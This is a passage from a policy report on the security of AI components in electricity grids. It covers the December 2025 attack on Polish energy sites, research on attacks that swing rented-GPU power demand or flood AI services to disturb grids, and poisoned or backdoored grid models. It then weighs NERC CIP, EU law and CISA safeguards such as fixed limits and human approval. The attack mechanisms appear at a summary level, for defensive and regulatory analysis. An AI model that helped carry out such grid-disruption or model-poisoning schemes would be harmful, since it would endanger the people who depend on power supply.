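CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers broke into a wind farm and from there reached the plant through a private mobile-data network that the local grid operator used to communicate with both sites. The network allowed any two of its devices to connect, and the plant's mobile controller still had its default password.

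The attackers explored the plant's network for a week, then stopped three Siemens PLCs and locked them with a password, but no customer lost heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way, so plant staff first blamed a contractor's mistake. They began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. Restoring the PLCs from backups shortened the outage but erased their logs.

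CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds that this network setting was common in Poland and is probably widespread elsewhere. Investigators disagree about who was responsible. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while Dragos and the security company ESET named a different group with moderate confidence.

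AI did play a small part in Poland, as a tool. CERT Polska believes a language model probably wrote part of a program that destroyed files at a manufacturing company attacked on the same day. The code overwrote only portions of each file, apparently to save time, but this took longer than overwriting the whole file would have.

The outages in Ukraine lasted hours, and the Polish grid had enough spare capacity to withstand the loss of every site under attack. This record is a useful guide to what skilled attackers have achieved, but less so to what they could do to a grid where AI controls much more of the equipment, because no attacker has yet had the opportunity to target one.

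### Can attackers make data-centre demand swing?

Attackers could also disturb the grid by manipulating how much electricity AI systems use. GPUs, the processors that run most AI, use much more power when computing than when idle. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, July 2026) proposed that a customer could rent many GPUs in a data centre and switch them all between computing and idling at the same moment, making the building's demand rise and fall rapidly.

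The attack Ji and colleagues describe uses rented AI hardware against the power grid, without compromising an AI component. In the headline of *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids*, Fadilpašić (2026) described it as hijacking cloud accounts. A stolen account would work, but Ji and colleagues assume the attacker is a legitimate customer. They cite rental prices of $0.39 to $2.99 per GPU per hour, so 1,000 GPUs would cost about $390 to $2,990 per hour.

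The main simulation covers a 1 MW local grid on which the attacker's 1,000 GPUs make up about a quarter of demand and all switch at exactly the same time. In the worst case, 90% of the supply comes from sources such as solar panels, which connect to the grid through electronic inverters and have no heavy rotors to resist sudden changes.

Under these conditions, harmonic distortion, a measure of how far the current departs from a smooth wave, reached 46.8%, compared with a guideline of 13%. When inverters provided only 10% of the supply, distortion was 19.6%. In the worst case, the simulated grid also became unstable, with oscillations growing instead of fading.

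The formula printed in the paper may overstate the swing. It makes the GPUs' demand vary between −150 and 250 kW, so for part of each cycle they would feed power back into the grid, which real GPUs cannot do.

The paper's most alarming figure, an 81% loss of load, comes from a separate simulation of the European transmission grid. The simulation starts with a disturbance affecting 2% of total load, which would be 6,000 MW on a grid carrying 300,000 MW. That is far more than 1,000 GPUs could affect. The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) also stresses that nobody has shown how to synchronise a real fleet of cloud GPUs perfectly.

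The physical test used six GPUs on an 8 kW laboratory grid. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation, but the backup power unit turned some of it into slower fluctuations that distorted the current drawn from the grid. This confirms part of the mechanism at a small scale but does not show that the attack could destabilise a city's supply.

The closest thing to a reply from grid engineers is *Rented Oscillations*, a November 2026 paper by power-system researchers (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They write that a data centre's power electronics largely absorb swings that repeat thousands of times a second, which limits how far those swings reach beyond the local grid. They consider slower swings, of up to about five per second, a more serious threat because these can pass through to the transmission grid. In their scenario, the attacker uses false identities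 to get around limits on how much one customer can rent.

With permission, the team switched processors on a large supercomputer on and off once a second. The voltage at a laboratory about 1 km away varied in the same rhythm by 0.2 volts, well under 1% of mains voltage. The experiment used a small share of the machine, so it shows that the effect can travel but not that it would cause damage. The Spanish blackout gives some reason to take slow swings seriously, since the oscillation before the collapse repeated about 0.63 times a second. That oscillation did not come from an attack.

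The researchers also modelled a whole data centre and measured how far its demand swings, as a share of its average demand.

| Work in the data centre | Swing in demand |
|---|---|
| One job, or many jobs that an attacker has synchronised | 58% |
| Three large, uncoordinated jobs and many small ones | 29% |
| Many small, unrelated jobs | 12% |

The middle row involves no attacker, so large swings alone would not prove sabotage.

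Attackers could cause slower changes in power demand by targeting AI services. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (2026) explains that a flood of requests can make a data centre activate more servers, raising its demand within seconds or minutes. Inputs designed to make a model work inefficiently mostly prolong high consumption rather than raise the peak, which the hardware limits. Unlike the rented-GPU scheme, these attacks target AI components and affect the grid indirectly.

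A sudden drop in demand can be just as disruptive, because generators then produce too much power and the frequency rises. In July 2024, a fault near the data centres of Northern Virginia cut demand by about 1,500 MW at once. The Next Web reports that regulators saw no crisis but set up a task force to study the danger. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes a 2026 event in which data centres on PJM's grid shed 3,000 MW in seconds.

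## Which laws and international norms cover AI components?

Regulators wrote most of the binding rules on grid security before power companies used much AI. The rules usually treat an AI component as ordinary software, and how strictly they apply depends on how quickly a fault in it could affect the grid. The European Union's AI Act is the main exception, because it names poisoning and evasion among the attacks that some AI systems must withstand. Those requirements do not apply until December 2027.

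### The 15-minute test

Power companies in the United States and most of Canada must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces them, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

The standards protect the bulk electric system (BES), which is roughly the grid at 100 kilovolts and above and the larger power stations connected to it. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* gives the main thresholds for generation: a single unit above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or a plant above 75 MVA. The standards mostly exclude local distribution networks.

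Under NERC's glossary, an individual device is covered if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the bulk grid needs to run reliably. The 15 minutes are counted from when the device acts wrongly or fails to act, not from when an intruder first reaches it. Malicious code could sit in a relay for a year, and the relay would still be covered if it could cause harm within minutes of a fault. A company also can't exclude a device on the grounds that spare lines or generators would make up for the damage.

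Companies group these devices into BES Cyber Systems and rate each system as high, medium or low impact. According to the Federal Register (2025), the rating depends on what the system does and the risk it could pose to the grid. Transmission operators' control centres are often rated high, and systems at a power station of 1,500 MW or more can be rated medium. Low-impact systems have far fewer obligations.

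A day-ahead forecasting system does not normally meet the test, because a false forecast for tomorrow evening does not affect the grid for hours, even if it later contributes to a reserve shortage. A forecast that fed an automatic dispatch program every five minutes would be harder to exclude.

An automatic voltage controller on the transmission grid clearly meets the test, because it can change transformer settings within seconds or minutes. The controller in Chung and Zhang's simulation would not be covered, because it ran a local distribution grid.

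The control-room assistant is the difficult case. California's pilot handles requests for planned maintenance, so staff would usually have time to correct a wrong answer, but an assistant that recommends switching during an emergency could lead an operator to open the wrong line within minutes. NERC's guidance lists situational awareness among the functions that matter for reliability, and companies already protect the control-room displays that operators use to make decisions. If operators rely on an assistant in the same way, the same reasoning should apply to it, although a company might argue that the operator would cause the harm.

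An AI system that doesn't meet the test can still come under the standards because of the network it runs on. If a forecasting server shares a protected network with a high- or medium-impact system, the server counts as a Protected Cyber Asset, and many of the same rules on access, patches and configuration apply. A company can avoid these duties by moving the server to the office network, where it is further from the control systems but may be less well guarded.

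### Does retraining count as a controlled change?

CIP-010-4, the standard on configuration changes, requires a company to record a baseline for each high- or medium-impact system. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, the installed software and its versions, any custom software, the open network ports and the security patches. The company must authorise any change to these items and check that security controls still work.

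Retraining changes the numbers inside a model, but Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* points out that a vendor can update a model without changing any part of the baseline. The standard does not settle whether a trained model is custom software. If a company lists the model file and its version in the baseline as custom software, each retraining becomes a controlled change. If it lists only the program that runs the model, it could retrain every month without triggering a review.

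The choice matters if an attacker is gradually poisoning the demand records. A review would at least give someone a reason to compare the new model with the old one. It might not reveal the poisoning, since the standard covers security controls and does not require a test of the training data.

CIP-010-4 also requires companies to verify the source and integrity of new software when the supplier provides a way to do so. This requirement covers commercial and open-source programs but not custom software, and a company would probably list a model it trained itself as custom.

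Ampyx Cyber recommends reopening an approval when an AI tool gains new permissions, connects to another system or no longer needs a person to approve its actions. These changes turn an advisory tool into a controller, as happened at Swissgrid. They could also mean the tool now meets the 15-minute test, but most companies' procedures have no agreed list of AI changes that should prompt a check.

AI-written controller code is easier to classify. Once an engineer installs it on a high- or medium-impact system, it counts as custom software under the standard, and the company must authorise the change. The same rules apply whether an AI agent or a person wrote the code.

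### May grid data go to a cloud model?

The CIP standards allow companies to send grid data to a cloud service, but they restrict BES Cyber System Information, which could help someone gain access to a protected system or threaten its security. A diagram of a control network with device addresses would normally qualify, but yesterday's total demand would not. CIP-004-7 requires companies to authorise the people who can obtain and use this information, review their access and withdraw it from anyone who no longer needs it.

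Encryption makes it easier to comply when the cloud service only stores files, because a provider without the key cannot read them. It helps less with a language model, which normally needs readable text to answer questions about it. An engineer who pastes a control-network diagram into a public chatbot has probably put their employer in breach of the standard.

Auditors already find problems with simpler cloud services. Energy Central discusses a case from FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), a staff report that does not bind the Commission. A company used a cloud service to control physical access to its sites but had no written agreement dividing the security responsibilities, so it could not show that it complied with CIP-004-7 or CIP-010-4. A company that sends protected data to a cloud AI model without such an agreement could have the same difficulty.

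Running a control function in the cloud raises a further problem, because the standards assume that a company can identify and manage the devices involved. NERC's draft of CIP-002-8 includes "associated data centers" in its definition of a control centre, which might bring a cloud provider's buildings within the rules. In March 2026, FERC approved 11 standards that allow virtualisation, in which several software-based computers share one physical machine (Federal Register, 2026). Rules for third-party cloud services are a separate project.

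Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes NERC's proposal for a "100-series" of standards that would exist alongside the current ones and give companies more flexibility in cloud and third-party environments. Until NERC finishes these standards, a company that wants a cloud-hosted AI model to operate part of the bulk grid has no clear way to comply.

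### What supplier rules require

CIP-013-2 requires companies to have a plan for managing supply chain risk when they buy high- or medium-impact systems. The plan must cover how vendors report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the buyer can verify software, and how both sides control the vendor's remote access. It does not have to cover where a model's training data came from, who else can alter the model, or how the vendor tests it for backdoors.

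The standard also places no direct duty on vendors. NERC can penalise a power company for lacking a plan, but not an engineering firm whose coding assistant was compromised. Security requirements bind such a firm only if a client writes them into a contract.

FERC's Order No. 912 (2025) called for stronger supply chain rules, including for Protected Cyber Assets. The purchasing rules could then cover an AI assistant on a control-room network even if it does not meet the 15-minute test. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) lists a standards project that resulted from the order and recommends guidance on checking vendors' answers about their own security.

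### NERC's and FERC's latest statements on AI

NERC lists attacks on AI as a risk but has not proposed a standard for them. For the Roadmap, it asked the industry in July 2025 to rank 34 security risks, including the targeting of AI tools. Its hypothetical scenario for early adopters was a poisoned dataset that would make automatic voltage systems move transformer settings back and forth until customers lost power.

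The final recommendations, published in January 2026, include stronger logins for remote access, protection for data sent over public networks, and higher priority for the cloud project. None is specific to AI. In July, the NERC presentation *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) still listed AI and cloud use among the developments NERC evaluates the standards against.

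FERC's staff addressed AI more directly in a 13 October 2026 report on the year's CIP audits. They found that companies were increasingly using what the report calls "super intelligence" tools in networks covered by the standards. Its examples, ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, are ordinary office products. Ampyx Cyber reports that companies generally had the tools under control but managed access to them in different ways.

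The staff tied the tools to three existing requirements in CIP-004-7, on granting access, withdrawing it and protecting sensitive information, and did not create a new standard. The audits covered only several companies. The report deals with access to systems and data, so it provides no evidence on whether anyone had tampered with a model.

The same audits found two cases in which a parent company or contractor controlled generation for several operators from one control centre. Each operator rated its own systems as low impact, although together they met the criteria for medium impact. Neither case involved AI, but the same could happen if a vendor's AI ran ten solar farms of 200 MW each. No farm would reach the 1,500 MW threshold for a medium-impact generation control centre, but the vendor would control 2,000 MW.

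### When is AI a high-risk safety component in the EU?

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

The Act's introductory text describes such components more narrowly, as those that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring systems and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. The text excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

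This gives different results from NERC's test, which depends on how fast harm could follow. The table shows how each would probably apply, but neither column is an official ruling.

| AI system | Meets NERC's 15-minute test? | High-risk under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead demand forecaster | No | Probably not |
| Assistant for planning maintenance outages | Probably not | Probably not |
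| Assistant that advises on emergency switching | Arguably | Depends on whether the provider intends it for a safety function |
| Automatic voltage controller on the transmission grid | Yes | Unclear |
| Learned fault detector that disconnects equipment | Yes, on the bulk grid | Yes |

The voltage controller's status is unclear because its failure could damage equipment, which fits the definition, but the grid may need it to function, which doesn't fit the introductory text. That text helps courts interpret the Act but can't override its articles. A provider can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow or preparatory task, but must document that assessment.

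Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and reduce the risk that a system that keeps learning after deployment will reinforce its own errors. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no minimum thresholds, such as how many manipulated readings a voltage controller must withstand, so much will depend on technical standards.

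These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted that year, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for AI used in electricity supply. A system on the market before then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that buys a model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the provider having to meet Article 15.

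The Act deals with retraining more explicitly than CIP-010-4. If a provider describes planned changes in the original assessment, later learning that stays within them does not require a new assessment, but other changes can require one. Poisoned data could still get into a model during planned retraining, but the provider would have had to consider that risk in advance.

### Other EU duties

Three other EU laws cover electricity companies or their suppliers whether or not they use high-risk AI.

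NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive for essential services, applies to most medium-sized and large electricity companies through national law. Companies must manage risks to all the networks and information systems they use to provide their services, so a day-ahead forecasting model is covered even if its failure would not affect the grid within 15 minutes. They must also consider their suppliers' security. NIS2 does not list engineering as a sector, but a firm that maintains clients' control systems remotely may count as a managed service provider.

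The EU's network code on electricity cybersecurity adds rules for companies whose failure could disrupt cross-border power flows. Authorities identify these companies with an index of potential impact. The companies must assess their risks and apply minimum controls, or advanced ones where the potential impact is greatest. A small local utility may be outside the code even if it uses the same AI model as a national grid operator.

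The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to design products securely, list the main software components and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Most of these requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. The Act would cover commercial engineering software with a built-in AI assistant and controllers that contain a trained model. It generally would not cover a free model published without any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such a model into a product must check it carefully.

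A high-risk AI product that is also subject to the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements. The manufacturer's risk assessment must still cover attacks specific to AI.

### Would a company have to report a poisoned model?

Under most of these laws, a poisoned model could be reportable even if it caused no outage, but only if it met a threshold for importance or potential harm.

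| Rule | Who reports, and first deadline | Poisoned model, no outage |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-008-6 | Power company: one hour for a compromise, end of the next day for an attempt | Yes, if the model is part of a high- or medium-impact system |
| US CIRCIA rule, as proposed | Infrastructure company: 72 hours | Only if the loss of integrity or the effect on operations is substantial |
| EU NIS2 | Electricity company: 24 hours | Yes, if it could cause severe disruption or financial loss |
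| EU electricity code | Company important to cross-border flows: four hours | Yes, if the company rates the attack as high or critical |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer: 24 hours | Yes, if attackers exploited a flaw in the product or severely compromised its security |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Provider of high-risk AI: two days for serious disruption of infrastructure | No, unless it caused serious harm |

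*Four Years In* explains that before CIP-008-6, companies had to report only compromises that disrupted the grid's functions. They must now report attempts as well, though each company sets its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. NERC received three reports of attempted compromises for 2024 and one qualifying report for 2025, according to RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026). These totals do not count attacks on AI separately, and they leave out most of the systems that don't meet the 15-minute test.

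The United States has been preparing a broader reporting duty under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, but companies do not have to report under it until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to complete it. The rule was apparently still unfinished at the start of October 2026, when Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* discussed CISA's town halls about it. The article also warns that one incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline.

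In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, ahead of its other main requirements. NIS2 requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month after that.

Suppose an attacker poisons a day-ahead forecaster so that the operator buys more reserve than it needs. In North America, the operator would probably not have to report this under CIP-008-6, because the forecaster doesn't meet the 15-minute test. It might have to under NIS2 if the cost or the potential disruption were severe. If the attacker instead poisoned a voltage controller on the transmission grid, a North American operator would have to report it within one hour, even if the controller had not yet malfunctioned.

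The deadlines start only when someone recognises the problem. If engineers mistake the poisoned data for a normal change in demand, no deadline begins.

### Limits on Chinese AI models

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese AI models from sensitive infrastructure and federal contract work. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that the chairs consider the growing use of these models a security risk and expect that removing them later would take years. Their recommendation is not law. The CIP standards require companies to assess supplier risk but do not ban models from any particular country.

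Models are expected to be hard to remove, which is a good reason to decide early whether to ban them, particularly when they are built into equipment that stays in service for decades. But a model's country of origin is an imprecise guide to the risks examined here. A utility can run a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers without sending any data abroad, although the model could still contain a backdoor. An American model is no safer if an attacker has altered the copy a utility downloads. A ban would make it harder for one government to influence suppliers, but utilities would still have to check the models they were allowed to use.

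### UN norms against attacks on infrastructure

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Under the norms, states should also protect their own infrastructure, help other states that come under attack and take reasonable steps to secure supply chains. UN members have repeatedly endorsed the norms, most recently in a working group's final report in July 2025.

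The norms are voluntary, and the UN has no penalty for breaking them. International law, including the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and the rules that protect civilians in war, is binding. But states disagree about how some of it applies to cyber operations that cause no physical damage.

Compliance since 2015 has been poor. The General Assembly called on states to follow the experts' report on 23 December 2015, the same day intruders cut power to parts of Ukraine. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks including those on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, and imposed sanctions on a Russian research institute over the Triton malware. These measures by one government did not prevent the 2025 attacks on Poland, which investigators also linked to Russia.

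Such failures do not prove that the norms have no effect, because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. The norms also give governments an agreed standard to cite when they accuse another state. But an accusation depends on identifying the attacker, and investigators could not agree on which group attacked Poland.

None of the 11 norms mentions AI, but the norm on infrastructure would cover intentionally causing a blackout by poisoning a model, just as it would cover causing one by opening a breaker. It might not cover secretly copying a utility's model, or planting a backdoor without using it, because neither damages the infrastructure or impairs its service. It is debatable whether the norm would cover poisoning that only raises a grid operator's costs.

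### Do existing rules suffice?

The case for relying on existing rules is that AI is software, and an attacker usually has to get past the same logins, network boundaries and vendor controls to reach it as to reach other software. Schlottmann argues in *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* that AI changes how power companies may support and document their compliance, but not their basic obligations. FERC's staff similarly applied existing access rules to chatbots.

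New rules also take time, and uncertainty in the meantime can do harm. In another scenario in NERC's survey, a utility cancels a cloud security product while it waits for guidance, and an intruder then stays in a large company's networks for more than 200 days. The scenario is invented, but the dilemma is plausible for a company that can't tell whether auditors will accept a new tool.

This argument is strongest for attacks that begin with a break-in. It is weaker when false data arrives by a permitted route, such as a weather feed, a contractor's maintenance request or a vendor's scheduled update. In those cases, the attacker may never enter the utility's network, and every access control may work as intended.

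Record-keeping rules are another weak point. CIP standards require companies to keep certain security logs, mainly of logins and detected malware, for 90 days. Investigating an AI assistant also requires records of its prompts and tool calls, and Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* asks whether utilities log enough of these to reconstruct an incident. The AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which is still short for investigating a model that someone has poisoned gradually.

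Utility Dive notes that "the model determined it" will not satisfy an auditor who asks why an AI security tool flagged one event and ignored another. A contributor to Energy Central argues that nobody can definitively audit a language model and that AI agents should therefore never control systems that operate or monitor the bulk grid. CIP-004 already requires background checks and training for people with access to important systems, and an AI agent can undergo neither. But an agent that works through an employee's account may inherit that person's access without anyone deciding whether it should.

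Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO argue that infrastructure laws in Australia and elsewhere are based on two assumptions, that companies know the boundaries of their systems and that they can observe what happens inside them. Shadow AI undermines both, so a company can appear compliant without being able to prove it. Thapa and colleagues add that existing frameworks give operators little guidance on vendor-controlled models.

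The largest gap in North America affects OT whether or not it uses AI. NERC found that most of the OT used to generate, transmit and balance power is now outside the medium- and high-impact categories. Many wind, solar and battery sites are low impact or too small for the CIP standards, and outside companies often control them remotely. NERC could fix the retraining problem by adding trained models to the CIP-010 baseline, but that change alone would not protect a model at any of these sites. FERC approved stronger protection for low-impact systems in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), but NERC expects many basic controls to remain optional there, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password.

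## What safeguards do official guidance and engineering practice call for?

Official guidance mostly calls for utilities to limit the damage a compromised AI component can do. They can restrict what the component connects to and which settings it can change, and keep a way to run the grid without it. Nearly all of these measures come from older engineering practice, and researchers have tested few of them on AI.

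### The December 2025 principles

The main guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries issued on 3 December 2025. It sets out four voluntary principles and leaves most technical choices to each company.

Suppose a utility runs a 20-kilovolt (kV) local grid and wants to buy a machine learning model that recommends voltage settings. Every 15 minutes, the model would read measurements and a weather forecast, then suggest a target voltage for each of 40 transformers. An operator would accept or reject each suggestion. The table lists the decisions this utility would make by applying the principles.

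| Principle | Decisions about the voltage model |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | What mistakes could the model make? Which of them must the vendor fix? How will operators check its advice against other instruments? |
| Consider AI use in OT | Would the existing voltage regulators do the job? What data may leave the control network, and may the vendor train on it? |
| Establish governance and assurance | Who can approve a new version of the model? Which tests must it pass first? |
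| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Which suggestions need approval? When does the grid return to conventional control? |

The second principle could lead the utility to drop the project. Ordinary regulators already hold a fixed voltage without AI, and CISA advises companies to consider established tools before more complex ones. NSA (2025) goes further and recommends AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The utility could set a target before buying, such as cutting energy losses by 2% with no more than 20 setting changes per transformer per day.

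The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The utility might let a language model explain a suggested voltage, but not choose the voltage.

The utility should also decide early how its data may be used. Network diagrams and control logic remain useful to attackers for years. Voltage readings become less useful sooner, but a model trained on them may retain some of the information after the utility deletes the originals. The contract should therefore state whether the vendor may train models on the readings.

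### Network zones and one-way data

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It calls for owners to group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control every connection between zones. Owners also give each zone a target security level, from 1 (protection against accidental or casual misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

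The utility might put the transformer controllers in one zone, the control-room servers in a second and the AI model in a third. If an intruder takes over the AI server, firewalls between the zones should stop the intruder from reaching the controllers. One careless setting can defeat this separation, as it did on the mobile network that attackers used in Poland.

Zones would not stop false weather data, which would reach the voltage model through an approved connection.

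CISA also prefers designs in which the OT network sends data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to OT. A data diode enforces this in hardware, for example with an optical link that has only a transmitter at the OT end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who controlled the AI server could not reach the OT network through that link.

The model's advice cannot be sent back automatically either, so an operator would have to read each suggestion on a separate screen and enter it by hand. One suggestion every 15 minutes for each of 40 transformers would mean 160 entries an hour, which would take 80 minutes at 30 seconds each.

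The utility could have the model suggest only larger changes, run the model inside the control network, or open a narrow return connection that carries only recommended settings. The last two options bring back some of the risk the diode removed.

### Zero trust inside the control network

Zero trust means that no user or device gets access merely because it is already on the network, since an intruder is assumed to have broken in. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) applies the idea to industrial equipment. The agency wrote the guide with four other US federal bodies and released it on 29 April. The guide does not discuss AI, but much of its advice applies to the voltage model.

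For example, some controllers can set permissions for individual data points. The model could then read voltages and write one value, the recommended setting, but not change the controller's program. The vendor could connect remotely only during agreed maintenance periods. The model should also have its own account, because the December principles call for logs that distinguish an AI system's actions from those of people and other machines.

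Zero trust as used in office IT doesn't work everywhere in operational technology (OT), because many old devices cannot check who is sending them commands and operators need emergency access when the normal login fails.

The guide generally ranks digital signatures above encryption for OT. A signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody altered it in transit, and an expired certificate need not stop the equipment from communicating. However, a compromised meter could still sign false readings.

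Utilities that already follow the IEC 62443 standards have done some of the work that zero trust requires. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* refers to a 2024 paper from ISA, the automation society that developed the standards, on how such utilities can achieve zero trust aims.

### Fixed limits outside the model

Fixed limits restrict the damage from a model's bad recommendation, whatever caused it. The utility can program them into each transformer's controller, where the model cannot change them.

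Suppose the voltage must stay between 19 and 21 kV. The controller accepts targets from 19.4 to 20.6 kV, moves by at most 0.25 kV at a time and makes no more than 20 changes a day.

| Present target | Model recommends | Controller applies | Limit that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 kV | 20.2 kV | 20.2 kV | None |
| 20.0 kV | 22.0 kV | 20.25 kV | Size of change |
| 20.5 kV | 22.0 kV | 20.6 kV | Highest target |
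| 20.0 kV, after 20 changes that day | 20.2 kV | 20.0 kV | Number of changes |

Without the daily limit, a compromised model could move the target up and down 96 times a day and wear out the switching equipment, even if each setting was safe on its own.

An attacker could also exploit the daily limit. If the model starts making needless changes at midnight, it will use up all 20 before 5 a.m., and the target will stay fixed for the rest of the day. The system should therefore return to conventional control when it reaches the limit.

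A safe target at the transformer doesn't guarantee a safe voltage for every customer. If solar panels raise the voltage by 0.6 kV at the far end of a line, a permitted target of 20.6 kV produces 21.2 kV there. The utility would need a meter at that end, with a separate connection to the controller.

Someone must also keep the limits up to date, because wrong limits let unsafe actions through in Rafy's tests.

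### Human approval

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of operational technology (OT) unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. But nobody can properly judge 160 suggestions an hour, and staff who come to rely on a tool may stop checking it.

If the utility lets the controller make changes of up to 0.1 kV automatically and requires an operator to approve larger ones, the limit should apply to the total change since an operator last checked the setting. Otherwise, a compromised model could raise the target from 20.0 to 20.6 kV within 90 minutes, in six steps of 0.1 kV, without anyone approving it.

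The December principles also suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensor data, including voltage readings. The utility could go further and include deliberately bad suggestions in training exercises to see how many its staff reject. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans.

### Manual fallback and a clean copy of the model

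CISA advises companies to set thresholds at which control returns from AI to a conventional system. Here, the ordinary regulators could take over with a target of 20 kV if the weather data stopped arriving or an independent meter read above 20.8 kV for five minutes. Frequent attempts to exceed the fixed limits would also be a good reason to switch.

Manual operation is the last resort, and it requires staff who still know how to do it. Ukrainian companies restored supply manually after the 2015 attack. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), predicts that AI will gradually replace workers and leave fewer chances for people to step in. Regular practice would slow the loss of skills but could not replace staff who had left.

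After an attack, the utility must also restore a version of the model it trusts. The zero trust guide recommends making a full backup immediately before and after each configuration change, and testing backups regularly. For the voltage model, a useful backup would include the model file, its training data, the surrounding software and the test results.

A utility can check a backup of its model with a hash, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that the model hasn't changed since the utility saved it, but the model may already have been poisoned by then. If the utility retrains monthly and keeps only the last three versions, an attacker who began poisoning the training data six months ago will have affected all three, and the utility would need an older version.

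The guide also advises keeping licensed engineering software on site, which would help during an outage like the one at MathWorks. Investigators should copy a device's logs before anyone restores it, because restoring the PLCs at the Polish plant erased their logs.

### Vendors, retraining and testing time

A utility may not be able to find out what is in a product it has bought. CISA recommends asking vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The list's minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so a vendor could supply a complete list without revealing where the training data came from. Older OT products rarely have such a list.

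The December principles go further and suggest contract terms that require vendors to tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice, and that let customers switch AI features off. A large utility can probably insist on these terms, but a small one may have to accept the standard contract. A small utility can still look at how the vendor handles known security flaws, as the zero trust guide suggests.

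The December principles recommend updating models with new operating data to keep them accurate, but each update can introduce poisoned data and make earlier tests less relevant. The zero trust guide says each change to OT should go through engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews. If these reviews take six weeks and the vendor retrains the model every month, the utility will approve each version after a newer one has come out. The utility could accept only two new versions a year, but the model's advice would become less accurate as customers installed solar panels.

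Testing time is scarce because the grid runs continuously. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test equipment and moving to the live system only after enough testing elsewhere. The utility could then run the voltage model alongside the existing regulators without letting it control anything. Two weeks of this in April would show little about how the model handles a January cold spell or an August heatwave. A full year would cover every season but probably wouldn't include an attack, so the utility would also have to simulate attacks.

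### Which safeguards have researchers tested on AI?

The table separates measures that researchers have tested on power or nuclear AI from those that engineers have carried over from conventional systems.

| Measure | Tests on AI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network zones and one-way data | None known | Long use in industry |
| Fixed limits on settings | None known | Long use in conventional controllers |
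| Separate check of each action | Simulations | Rafy's and Xia's checks worked when their data was correct |
| Human approval | Almost none | NRT-Bench had no human approver |
| Manual fallback | None known | Recovery from attacks on conventional systems |
| Restoring a clean copy | None known | Recovery of ordinary PLCs in Poland |
| Robust training | Simulations | Good results against the kinds of attack used in training |

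The lack of tests matters less for measures that don't depend on how the software works. A data diode blocks incoming traffic whatever software runs on the other side, and a controller can reject a target of 22 kV however the model produced it. Both should work about as well with AI as with older software.

Human approval and clean copies carry over less well because they depend on someone recognising bad advice or a poisoned model. Experiments with working control-room staff would therefore be especially useful.

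### NIST's unfinished profiles

NIST is preparing two more detailed documents, but neither is ready. Both are "profiles", which apply a general framework to a particular field.

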